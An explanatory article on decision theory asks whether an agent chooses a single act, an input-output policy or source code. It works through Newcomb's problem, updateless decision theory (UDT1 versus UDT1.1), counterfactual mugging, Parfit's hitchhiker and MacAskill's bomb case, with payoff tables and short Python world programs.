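# Input-Output Functions or Source Code: What an Agent Chooses in Decision Theory

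## What could an agent be choosing: an act, a function or a program?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Most of the field's well-known disputes are about how to value the options, but a rule that tells an agent to take the best option also needs an account of what the options are. They could be at least three kinds of thing. An act is a single output on a single occasion, such as switching on a lamp. A policy is a function that assigns an output to every possible input, where the input is all of the agent's memory and present observations. A program is source code that computes a policy.

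### Four policies and any number of programs

A lamp controller is about the simplest agent that shows the difference. It reads a light sensor, which gives 0 in the dark and 1 in daylight, and it outputs 0 to turn the lamp off or 1 to turn it on. On any evening it performs one of two acts. It has four possible policies, because it could pair either output with each input. With *n* inputs and *m* outputs, there are *m*ⁿ policies.

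| Policy | Output in the dark (0) | Output in daylight (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the sensor | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse the sensor | 1 | 0 |

Most owners would want the sensor reversed. Here are two short programs, in the language Python, that do it:

```python
def by_table(x):
    answers = {0: 1, 1: 0}
    return answers[x]

def by_sum(x):
    return 1 - x
```

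The first program looks up its answer and the second calculates it, but someone watching only the sensor and the lamp could not tell which was running. A programmer could write endlessly many programs that compute the same policy, for instance by adding seven and subtracting it again, or by factoring a large number before each answer and discarding the factors. These programs differ in speed, memory use and code. Logicians call a property extensional if it depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, and none of these differences is extensional.

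However, two programs share a policy only relative to a list of inputs. Given the input 5, which the sensor never sends, `by_sum` returns −4 and `by_table` stops with an error.

### Newcomb's problem

Whether the lamp controller chooses an act, a function or a program hardly matters, because nothing around it reacts to how it works or to what it would do on another occasion. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a situation where something does react. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969 (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*).

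An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice, put the million in box B if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and left. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

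| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor here is any party that acts on a forecast of what the agent does or would do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases its forecast on it.

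Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that box B is full, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would be 99% confident that the box is empty, so the expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, and she therefore takes one box.

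Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The predictor has already left, and box B contains either a million dollars or nothing, so the agent assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whichever act she is considering. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so she usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

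Functional decision theory is the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares. Its followers regard a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that very function would be best. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, draw the same contrast between an output of the decision function and a physical action. The predictor's model of the agent tracks the function she is computing, so in the scenario where the function's output is "both boxes" the forecast is almost surely "both boxes" too. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. (How anyone can coherently suppose a different output from a fixed function is a hard problem in its own right.)

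These calculations match those of evidential decision theory, but the two theories recommend different choices in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares use a fictional case in which smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Under the standard evidential calculation, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her decision and its presence doesn't depend on what her function returns.

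In functional decision theory as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, the agent computes a function but chooses only a single output for her actual input, though the theory's name may suggest that she chooses the function itself. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version in which agents compare whole policies, which makes a difference in certain dilemmas with several agents but in none that their paper treats. In updateless decision theory, as McAllister (2011) formulates it, the agent picks the best input-output mapping before considering any particular input and then applies it. Newcomb's problem can't be used to decide between these versions because it has only one input, so choosing an act is the same as choosing a policy.

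### The problem as a program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as source code S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and has to return an output Y. The world is a further program that calls S somewhere along the way, and the agent settles how that program runs by settling what S returns. This gives the idea of a world program, a model of the decision problem as a computation that returns the agent's utility. Dai keeps the utility function separate and applies it to the finished run; folding the two together is a convenience. Newcomb's problem comes out like this, with dollars for utility:

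```python
def world():
    forecast = predictor(agent)
    box_b = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The agent appears twice, once when the predictor examines it and once when it acts, and the code need not be the same both times. Dai points out that if a world program calls another subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S on the same input, then the choice of an output for S still has consequences for that program. A predictor could therefore run `by_table` to forecast an agent that runs `by_sum`. The link between the two is a logical dependence, which holds because of what they compute and not because one causes the other.

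In this program, the line `predictor(agent)` doesn't specify what the predictor receives. It might receive only the agent's outputs, or it might receive the source code, including any steps that don't affect those outputs. Differences between programs with the same policy can affect the payoff only if the predictor receives the source code.

Dai's set-up also distinguishes what the agent is from what it chooses. The agent is a program, but on receiving X it chooses a single output. A comment beneath the post instead describes a creator with enough time and computing power to fill in a giant lookup table with the best output for every input the program might meet. The program then works out what the entry for X would have been and returns it. On this proposal, the creator chooses a policy, and any code that reproduces the table will do.

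### Options in orthodox theory

Textbooks usually present a decision problem as a table. In Thoma's example, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are the available actions, the columns are states of the world outside the person's control (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not), and the cells are the outcomes. *Decision Theory*, a survey of the subject, lists both actions and policies among the options that a row can represent.

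This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In the later edition, Savage (1972) defines an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, which he calls consequences. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, instead start with a set of actions, each of which induces a map from states to consequences.

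For Savage, an act is a function from states of the world, known or unknown to the agent, to outcomes. Two-boxing is the function that takes "box B is full" to $1,001,000 and "box B is empty" to $1,000. The agent never learns which state she is in before she chooses, and the function contains no instructions for either. Savage's acts are easy to confuse with policies, which are functions from the information an agent has to what she does.

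Savage does arrive at something like a policy by another route. He holds that a person decides once, since "his one decision provides for all contingencies". Suppose that she is going to choose between acts *f* and *g* after finding out whether some event B has happened. Savage rewrites this as a single choice among four acts:

- *f* whether or not B happened
- *f* if B happened and *g* if not
- *g* if B happened and *f* if not
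- *g* whether or not B happened

These correspond to the four policies of the lamp controller. He then proves that, ties aside, the best of the four agrees on B with whichever of *f* and *g* she would prefer on learning that B had happened. So for Savage, she behaves the same way whether she plans everything in advance or waits to see what happens. But the construction assumes that what she gets in each state depends only on the act she has assigned to that state. This assumption fails if a predictor pays her when B happens based on what she would have done if B had not happened.

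Game theorists routinely work with whole plans. A strategy gives a player's move at each of her information sets, which are groups of positions she cannot tell apart when it is her turn. A card player who may hold a strong or a weak hand, and who may bet or fold with either, has four strategies. A strategy is therefore a policy whose inputs are information sets. Payoffs depend only on the combination of strategies, so two players who would make the same move at every information set are interchangeable in the game, however differently they think.

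### Trouble with options when nobody is predicting

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives reasons to doubt that acts are well understood, even in cases without predictors. A walker finds a berry that is in fact a blueberry, though for all she knows it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. If she eats it, she will be eating a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" counted as her option, the probability of poisoning given that option would be close to zero, and eating could come out best even if she were nearly sure that the berry was a tutsan. That description is too specific, and "eat something" is too vague because it also covers eating the cracker in her bag.

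So a description of an option should leave out whatever the agent is unsure of, but still distinguish the act from everything else she could do. Schwarz argues that these demands conflict. He uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman can voluntarily put his joints in thousands of slightly different positions, but he could not describe the one he adopts. Several philosophers have proposed that we really choose a decision or an attempt, which seems safer from outside interference. Schwarz replies that this does not help the marksman much, because "decide to shoot at the target" fits thousands of his alternatives equally well, and he does not know a more exact description that would single one out.

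Schwarz's own solution starts from robots. A robot's decision module selects a motor command, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow. For example, it might learn that a command moves it left with probability 0.8 and, on a slippery floor, doesn't move it at all. Schwarz suggests that every rational agent has internal control states like these commands. Each state has a primitive label in the agent's probability function, and these labels are the agent's options. The labels have no descriptive content, but the agent has beliefs about what is likely to happen if she chooses each one. The objects of choice are therefore no longer ordinary propositions about the world, a drawback Schwarz accepts.

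An act in the sense of an output is close to one of these control states, because it is the command rather than what the command leads to. Schwarz's account also suggests a limit on what an agent can choose. He calls a decision available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Source code would not ordinarily pass this test, since the code is what turns beliefs and desires into a decision. A designer can choose a program, and so can an agent that can rewrite itself. For other agents, "choosing a program" has to mean something weaker, that the details of their code matter to how their outputs are evaluated.

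Two independent questions remain. The first is whether an agent should choose an act for the input it has received or a policy for all the inputs it might have received. A theorist could defend either answer without mentioning source code. The second is whether anything finer than a policy should count, so that two agents who would do the same on every input might still deserve different treatment because one looks its answers up and the other calculates them. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the decision and not to how the agent arrives at it. A lookup table with the single entry "one box" therefore does as well there as a philosopher who reasons to the same answer, although a predictor who read the code could pay them differently.

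## Why choose a whole function rather than one output?

Dai's 2009 proposal soon became known as updateless decision theory, and its followers call the first version UDT1. A UDT1 agent chooses one output for the input it has actually received. In February 2010 Dai described a small game in which this method goes wrong and proposed a revision, UDT1.1. A UDT1.1 agent chooses a whole policy, then looks up the output for its input. The game is probably the most direct argument for choosing functions, but it supports less than people sometimes claim, because UDT1 could already handle several of the problems they usually cite in favour of policies.

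### How a UDT1 agent picks its output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the programmer writes two things into the agent's code S. One is a list of world programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, covering the ways the world might be. The other is a utility function U that scores combinations of execution histories, where the history E₁ is a complete record of how P₁ runs. When an input X arrives, the agent goes through these steps:

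1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on X.
2. It looks through the world programs for anything that depends on that output, and works out how probable each combination of histories would then be.
3. It multiplies the probability of each combination by its utility and adds up the results.
4. It does the same for every other possible output and returns the one with the highest total.

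Here E is a combination of histories ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, and P_Y(E) is the probability of E on the supposition that S returns Y. The agent returns the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E) × U(E) over every E.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. No program can trace every consequence of its own output, so Dai gives the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent can't settle. He leaves how to build one as an open problem.

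The agent never updates the probabilities of the world programs on X. Often this makes no difference to what it chooses. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and its input is the list of colours drawn so far. Its output on the input "red" only affects the score in orderings that begin with a red ball. In 4/9 of those the second ball is also red, so the best output is 4/9. The UDT1 agent therefore gives the same answer as a Bayesian who updated on the first draw.

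Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov devised, removes this last condition. Omega, the customary name for a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent learns that the coin has landed heads. Dai's world program, slightly tidied, gives the agent $100 to start with:

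```python
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

Suppose that Omega predicts correctly. If S returns "pay" on the input "heads", the balance is $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way. Omega doesn't need to be very reliable for paying to be better. Paying costs $100 in half of the cases, so it gives the higher average balance as long as it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

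In counterfactual mugging, an agent that updates on seeing heads assigns tails a probability of zero. It refuses to pay, because paying would leave it with $0 instead of $100. The UDT1 agent pays, though whether paying makes sense once the coin has been seen is disputed. But the UDT1 agent decides by choosing a single output for a single input, so this problem gives it no reason to choose a whole function.

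### Two copies that have to choose differently

In the game that changed Dai's mind, Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. If they pick different options, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing. Both copies run the same code, so the world program calls S once on input 1 and once on input 2.

Copy 1, running UDT1, needs to know what S would return on 2 if it returned A on 1. Suppose it concludes that S would also return A on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 would go with B on 2, so the copies would choose the same option and get nothing. Now suppose it concludes that A on 1 would go with B on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 would go with A on 2, so both options look worth $10. Copy 1 has to break the tie somehow, and it takes A. Copy 2 goes through the same steps and also takes A, so they get nothing again.

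Nobody looking at the four possible policies would have this trouble.

| Policy | Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

A UDT1.1 agent calculates the expected utility of each policy *f*, just as a UDT1 agent does for each output. It picks the best policy, *f**, without using its input X, and then returns *f**(X). Two of the policies still tie, but the copies run the same code, so they choose the same one. If that is "A on 1, B on 2", copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. This tie is harmless, unlike the tie between outputs, which caused the problem because each copy broke it for its own input.

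Dai had often described UDT1 as if it found the best function, and he had assumed that choosing each output well would produce a good function. The game is a counterexample to that assumption.

The problem can arise without a tie, as a game in Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows. Alice and Bob, who run the same code, sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

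Slepnev means a strict version of the theories, in which the agent acts only on what it can prove. A UDT1 player who hears "press 1" tries to prove something like "if everyone who hears 'press 1' complies, the prize is $500". This has no easy proof, because the prize also depends on a partner who may have heard "press 2", and the supposition doesn't cover that input. A UDT1.1 player looks for proofs about whole policies, and "if everyone does as the experimenter says, the prize is $500" follows directly from the rules. Slepnev contrasts this with a game in which the players hear nothing and win $100 each if both press 1, $200 each if both press 2, and nothing if they differ. A UDT1 player can solve that game because Alice and Bob have the same input, so one supposition covers both.

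A reader of the post asked why obeying should require UDT1.1, since a player does better by obeying unless she thinks her obedience would make her partner less likely to obey. This seems right, because obeying earns $500 instead of $100 if the partner obeys, and $100 instead of nothing if the partner doesn't. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore obey. Slepnev answered that he preferred the setting with proofs because it separates what people know about the theories from what they hope, and that nobody can say what a UDT1 agent with a mathematical intuition would do until somebody formalises it. His game therefore reveals a gap in how a UDT1 agent traces consequences, but doesn't show that agents who choose single outputs must fail.

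Another variant he mentions gives a stronger reason to choose a whole function. It also has two numbered copies, but both prefer one of the winning arrangements. They get, say, $10 each for "A on 1, B on 2" and $9 each for the reverse. The two arrangements are no longer tied, but neither output is best regardless of what the other copy does. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to pick A, its best output is B, and if copy 2 expects copy 1 to pick B, its best output is A. Each copy then makes the best choice given the other's, but they get $9 each when they could have had $10.

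### Could the right beliefs have saved UDT1?

McAllister argued that Dai didn't need to revise the theory. Dai had left the mathematical intuition unspecified, so McAllister specified one in which copy 1 believes that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 returns, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 returns. Copy 1 then expects to win with A and lose with B, so it returns A. Copy 2 returns B by similar reasoning. They collect the money, both beliefs are true, and each copy has chosen only its own output.

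Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had started from the answer and worked back to beliefs that would produce it, and anyone could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any given problem. A proper defence would have to explain how an agent arrives at such beliefs.

McAllister then tried to derive the beliefs from conditions that don't mention the right answer:

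- The agent is certain what would happen after each output.
- What it expects from the output it actually returns does happen.
- If someone reached in and changed one copy's output while leaving the other copy alone, the result would be what the agent had expected from that changed output.

He went through every case and found that any beliefs meeting all three conditions win the game. But two sets of beliefs meet the conditions, one for each winning policy, and Nesov saw nothing in the problem that would justify an agent in being certain of one rather than the other. McAllister replied that the agent's builder could choose between them with an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

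The third condition holds the other copy's output fixed while one output varies. Game theorists use the same test for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only her own. Some equilibria are worse for every player than others. Suppose the numbered copies get $10 each if both pick A, $20 each if both pick B, and nothing if they differ. If each is certain that the other will pick A, both pick A. All three conditions then hold, but the copies get half of what they could have. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would work in general. His agent shows that choosing one output at a time can succeed in Dai's game, but in the example above, a UDT1.1 agent gets the $20 without first having to believe that its copy will pick B.

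### Not updating and choosing jointly

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses among policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, because doing so is one of the available policies, but an agent that conditions on its observations can't always follow the best policy. So whenever the two differ, the agent that chooses policies has the higher expected payoff, as calculated before any input arrives.

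The paper calls this method policy selection and says it is what makes a theory updateless. But a UDT1.1 agent, unlike an ordinary agent, does not update on its input and also chooses its outputs for all inputs together. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates these two features. It uses the term "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection" because an agent that selects a policy while still conditioning on its observations won't get the desired effect. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent could list all its policies, but if it has already set the probability of heads to 1, the policies that pay on heads leave it with $0 and those that refuse leave it with $100, so it will refuse however many inputs its policy covers.

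The transparent version of Newcomb's problem helps to isolate the other ingredient. Both boxes are now see-through. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. The agent has two possible inputs, and with a perfect predictor her four policies turn out like this:

| If box B is full, she takes | If box B is empty, she takes | Box B is | She gets |
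|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Only B | Both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Only B | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

An agent who sees that box B is full and treats its contents as settled would take both boxes to get an extra $1,000. A predictor who foresees this leaves box B empty, so she gets only $1,000. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the general point that evidential and causal decision theorists can fail to commit to a choice that looks worse on its own but is part of an optimal policy.

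An agent who refrains from updating can choose each output in the table separately instead of choosing a whole row. If she would take only box B on finding it full, she gets $1,000,000 whatever she would do on finding it empty, and if she would take both, she gets at most $1,000. She can therefore choose her output for the full box on its own. Her output for the empty box matters only if she would take both boxes when B is full, and in that case taking both when B is empty is better by $1,000.

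Combining the two choices gives four kinds of agent. We assume each recognises the logical dependence between itself and its copies or predictors.

| How the agent chooses | Counterfactual mugging | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Two numbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, then picks an output | Refuses | Takes both | No guarantee |
| Updates, then picks a policy | Refuses | Takes both | $10 each |
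| Doesn't update, picks an output (UDT1) | Pays | Takes only B | No guarantee |
| Doesn't update, picks a policy (UDT1.1) | Pays | Takes only B | $10 each |

The agent in the second row succeeds with the numbered copies because learning "my number is 1" rules out nothing that affects the payoff. The other copy still exists and still has to choose. Soares makes a related point about functional decision theory, saying that he used to credit policy selection with a lot of results that in fact come from not updating. His example is an agent who refuses blackmail because of how refusal affects the case where no blackmailer appears.

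The remaining reason to choose outputs jointly is coordination. A single agent can need to coordinate her outputs, so Yudkowsky and Soares are slightly too restrictive when they say in a footnote that joint choice matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Suppose an agent wakes up in a room that is either red or blue and has to press one of two buttons. A predictor forecasts which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and she gets $100 if the two buttons differ. She presses only one button, but she can win reliably only if her outputs for red and blue differ. The example still allows the weaker claim that joint choice matters only in problems that could be recast as several instances of the agent coordinating before any of them observes its input.

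### When one output at a time is enough

If a policy's expected utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the output for only one input, an agent can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. The urn has this form because each prediction has its own score.

In Dai's game with the copies, let *p* be the probability that copy 1 picks A and *q* the probability that copy 2 does, with each choosing independently. They pick differently with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), so each expects 10(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) dollars. Because of the *pq* term, the value of copy 1's output depends on what copy 2 does. Raising *p* increases the expected payoff if *q* is below one half and decreases it if *q* is above one half.

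Without such products, the expected utility is affine in the output probabilities, meaning that changing any one of them has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Work in 2024 on a version called UDT1.01 looked for tractable problems close to this condition, because a UDT1.1 agent can have so many policies that it would never finish comparing them. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each step and chooses between two acts, for ten steps. Counting the situation before the first observation, it may have to act after any of 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

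In UDT1.01's less computationally demanding procedure, the agent starts with a guess about its own policy in all the other situations it might be in. It then calculates which output would improve overall expected utility if given slightly more often in its present situation, and gives that output. With many situations and repeated corrections, the agent might reach a good policy, but it might also stop at one that no small change can improve. For example, if the numbered copies start out expecting the $9 arrangement, neither has any reason to shift towards the $10 one.

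Game theorists had already studied a similar problem without predictors or copies. In "The Absent-Minded Driver", Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry discuss a driver whose route home has two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another. Both exits give her the same input, so under any policy that doesn't use chance, she either leaves at the first, for 0, or drives past both, for 1.

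She does better by randomizing. If she continues with probability *p* at each exit, she leaves at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*². Her expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *p* = 2/3. The squared term appears because she may apply the same policy twice on one trip, so the value of continuing at one exit depends on what she does at the other.

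Slepnev says his argument in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* covers the driver. When all the players in a game have the same utility function, the combination of strategies that is best for everyone is also a Nash equilibrium, so a player can do her part without assuming that the others follow updateless decision theory. A reader objected that she might still do badly if the others had settled on something else. Slepnev agreed that she is only "justified in assuming" they will do their part, and said he was very unsure about the idea. The argument doesn't extend to players with different goals, such as the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. He regards standard expected utility theory as a special case of updateless decision theory, for ordinary problems with one player who forgets nothing.

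### Inputs that never occur

A policy has an entry for every input, including inputs the agent will never receive if she follows it. These unused entries can still make a policy better or worse, which may seem odd. In the transparent Newcomb table, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full box never sees one, but that entry costs her the million.

The problem is sharpest in Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert with no money on her. A driver offers to take her to town if and only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 once they arrive. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* treats transparent Newcomb as the same problem in another form. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the extra $1,000 behind.

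Chris Leong, in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, observes that the hitchhiker problem is hard to state if the driver is a perfect predictor. Such a driver would not pick up someone who never pays in town, so asking whether it is rational for her to refuse to pay once she gets there assumes a contradiction. By the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove any claim about how she fares.

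Leong shows that even a tiny error rate makes the question meaningful again. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, always stops if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A traveller who never pays then occasionally reaches town. If she values her survival at $1,000,000, refusing to pay is worth 0.0001 × $1,000,000, or $100, and being disposed to pay is worth $990,000. Reducing the error rate further hardly changes these figures, and at zero they would be $0 and $990,000. So it would be strange if the comparison became meaningless exactly when the driver became perfect.

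Leong's way out is to change what the driver predicts. Instead of asking what the traveller does in town, a situation that may be impossible, the driver asks how she would respond to an input that represents being in town. Leong's *Perfect Predictor* adds that updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty because it uses input-output maps. A program will accept the input "you are in town and the driver is waiting for his money" whether or not those words are true, and it will return something. The driver's forecast depends on that output, and the forecast decides whether she leaves the desert:

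```python
def world():
    if S("in town") == "pay":
        return 990000
    return 0
```

If S refuses, nobody receives the input "in town" in the ordinary way. The entry for that input still affects the payoff, because the driver consults it. An entry can affect the payoff because the agent acts on it or because a predictor consults it, but only the second is possible for an input that never occurs. The value belongs to the whole policy, so there is no need to say how well the traveller does in a town she can't reach.

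A commenter on *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* reaches a similar result by splitting the calculation in two. The agent first finds every place in the world that depends on her and cuts herself out of all of them, and only then plugs in the alternative strategies. A perfect predictor simply becomes one more of those places. (How the world program should refer to the agent it leaves a gap for is a question in itself.)

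One drawback of using functions this way is that a policy needs an output for every input a predictor might test, not only for those the world will actually send. If a predictor tested the lamp controller on 5, the input on which its two programs differ, the difference would matter. *A Short Note on UDT* also describes a limit. There may be situations that only agents with particular source code can get into, whatever they would do in response to their inputs, and updateless decision theory isn't designed for those.

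### Is every strategy a function?

UDT1.1 assumes that a function from inputs to outputs can represent anything an agent might do. Nesov denied this in a 2010 discussion with McAllister. He said that a strategy can be interactive, meaning that the environment prepares another input that depends on the agent's output to the first. He thought that only a program could specify such a strategy in general.

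In one guessing game, the agent has to find a number between 1 and 100 and hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A sensible agent might begin with 50, go to 75 on hearing "higher", and go to 88 on hearing "higher" again. The same word led to two different guesses, so no function from the latest word to a guess describes how the agent plays.

McAllister couldn't see what a function would leave out. He asked what could determine a program's output besides its source code and the input it remembers getting. Dai supported him by pointing out that the input includes the agent's entire memory. The player's second "higher" therefore comes with a record of her earlier guesses and the replies, so a function can return 75 after the first "higher" and 88 after the second.

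Nesov accepted that this works but doubted that it was worth doing. If inputs and outputs can be anything, a mapping between them can represent any strategy, so he saw little point in separating them. He suggested treating the whole strategy as the single product of the decision and leaving the history implicit in the agent's program. He also sketched an alternative in which an agent decides only its local act and treats everything it does elsewhere as part of the environment. Dai answered that he had tried this in UDT1 and had given it up because of the numbered copies.

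McAllister himself raised a different worry. An agent that can't put a limit on how much it will one day remember can't put a limit on the length of its inputs either, so it has infinitely many possible inputs and policies. UDT1.1, as Dai wrote it, requires the agent to calculate the expected utility of each policy and pick the policy with the highest. The agent would never finish, and there might not be a best policy. For example, an agent that wins as many dollars as the number it names has no best policy, because it could always have named a larger number.

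This did not trouble Nesov, who pointed out that any infinite object in a problem comes with a finite description, which the agent must turn into a finite description of a solution. He read UDT1.1 as a definition of an optimal decision, not a method for finding one. Where no maximum exists, the agent's computing resources limit how good a strategy it can find. McAllister accepted this reading but still wanted to know when such approximations are available. He added that UDT1 has a similar problem, since its agents may have to add up utilities over infinitely many combinations of histories.

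Even if a best policy exists, UDT1.1, read as a definition, doesn't guarantee that any agent could follow it. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one could number them all in a single list. If inputs can be any length, no such list can contain every function from inputs to outputs, even with only two possible outputs. Most of these functions therefore have no program that computes them, and an agent that runs on source code can't adopt such a function as its policy, however good it would be.

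## Once the input is known, is it rational to do what the best policy says?

The best policy sometimes requires an act that looks foolish to the agent once she knows her input. In counterfactual mugging she hands over $100 and gets nothing back, and in Parfit's hitchhiker she pays a driver who has already taken her to town. Paying is a good policy in both cases by the probabilities she held earlier, but she now knows that refusing would leave her better off. Many academic philosophers think she should refuse, and one of them has devised a case in which the agent dies if she follows the best policy.

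### A bomb in an open box

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. She knows from a note that this was the forecast. The predictor's forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again, so she has no reputation to protect.

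Suppose the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the bomb, and that she takes Left whenever she finds it empty. Before she sees anything, her two policies compare like this:

| On seeing a bomb in Left, she takes | Forecast right (all but 1 in 10²⁴) | Forecast wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb; she pays nothing | Bomb; she burns to death |
| Right | Bomb; she pays $100 | No bomb; she pays nothing |

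Let burning to death be as bad for her as losing *D* dollars. The first policy has an expected cost of *D*/10²⁴, and the second costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless *D* is more than about $10²⁶, which is a hundred trillion trillion dollars. (If no sum of money could make up for even a tiny risk of this death, she has no such *D*, and Right is the better policy too.)

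After seeing the bomb, the agent has only two acts to compare. Left means burning to death and Right means paying $100, so causal and evidential decision theorists take Right. A functional decision theorist supposes that her function returns "Left" on this input. The simulation would then also have returned "Left", so the box would have been empty and she would have saved $100. She therefore takes Left, even though she can see the bomb.

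MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would support the same criticism.

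The case depends on what the simulation saw, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, and the theories disagree only if it saw the bomb. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken Left under either policy, so a bomb could only be the result of an error. The agent's output on seeing the bomb would then have influenced no forecast, and under updateless decision theory she should also take Right.

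### Is she like a gambler who lost?

Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, replied to MacAskill that a theory should be judged by the expected utility it achieves under the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill's description includes the error rate, and at that rate agents who take Left almost always keep their $100 and are unharmed. Demski compares the objection to that of a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

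The comparison has a weakness, because the gambler made her choice before the dice fell and can't take it back, while the agent in front of the bomb hasn't chosen yet and could still pay the $100. Saying that the agent is already committed, like the gambler, assumes that she is choosing a policy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

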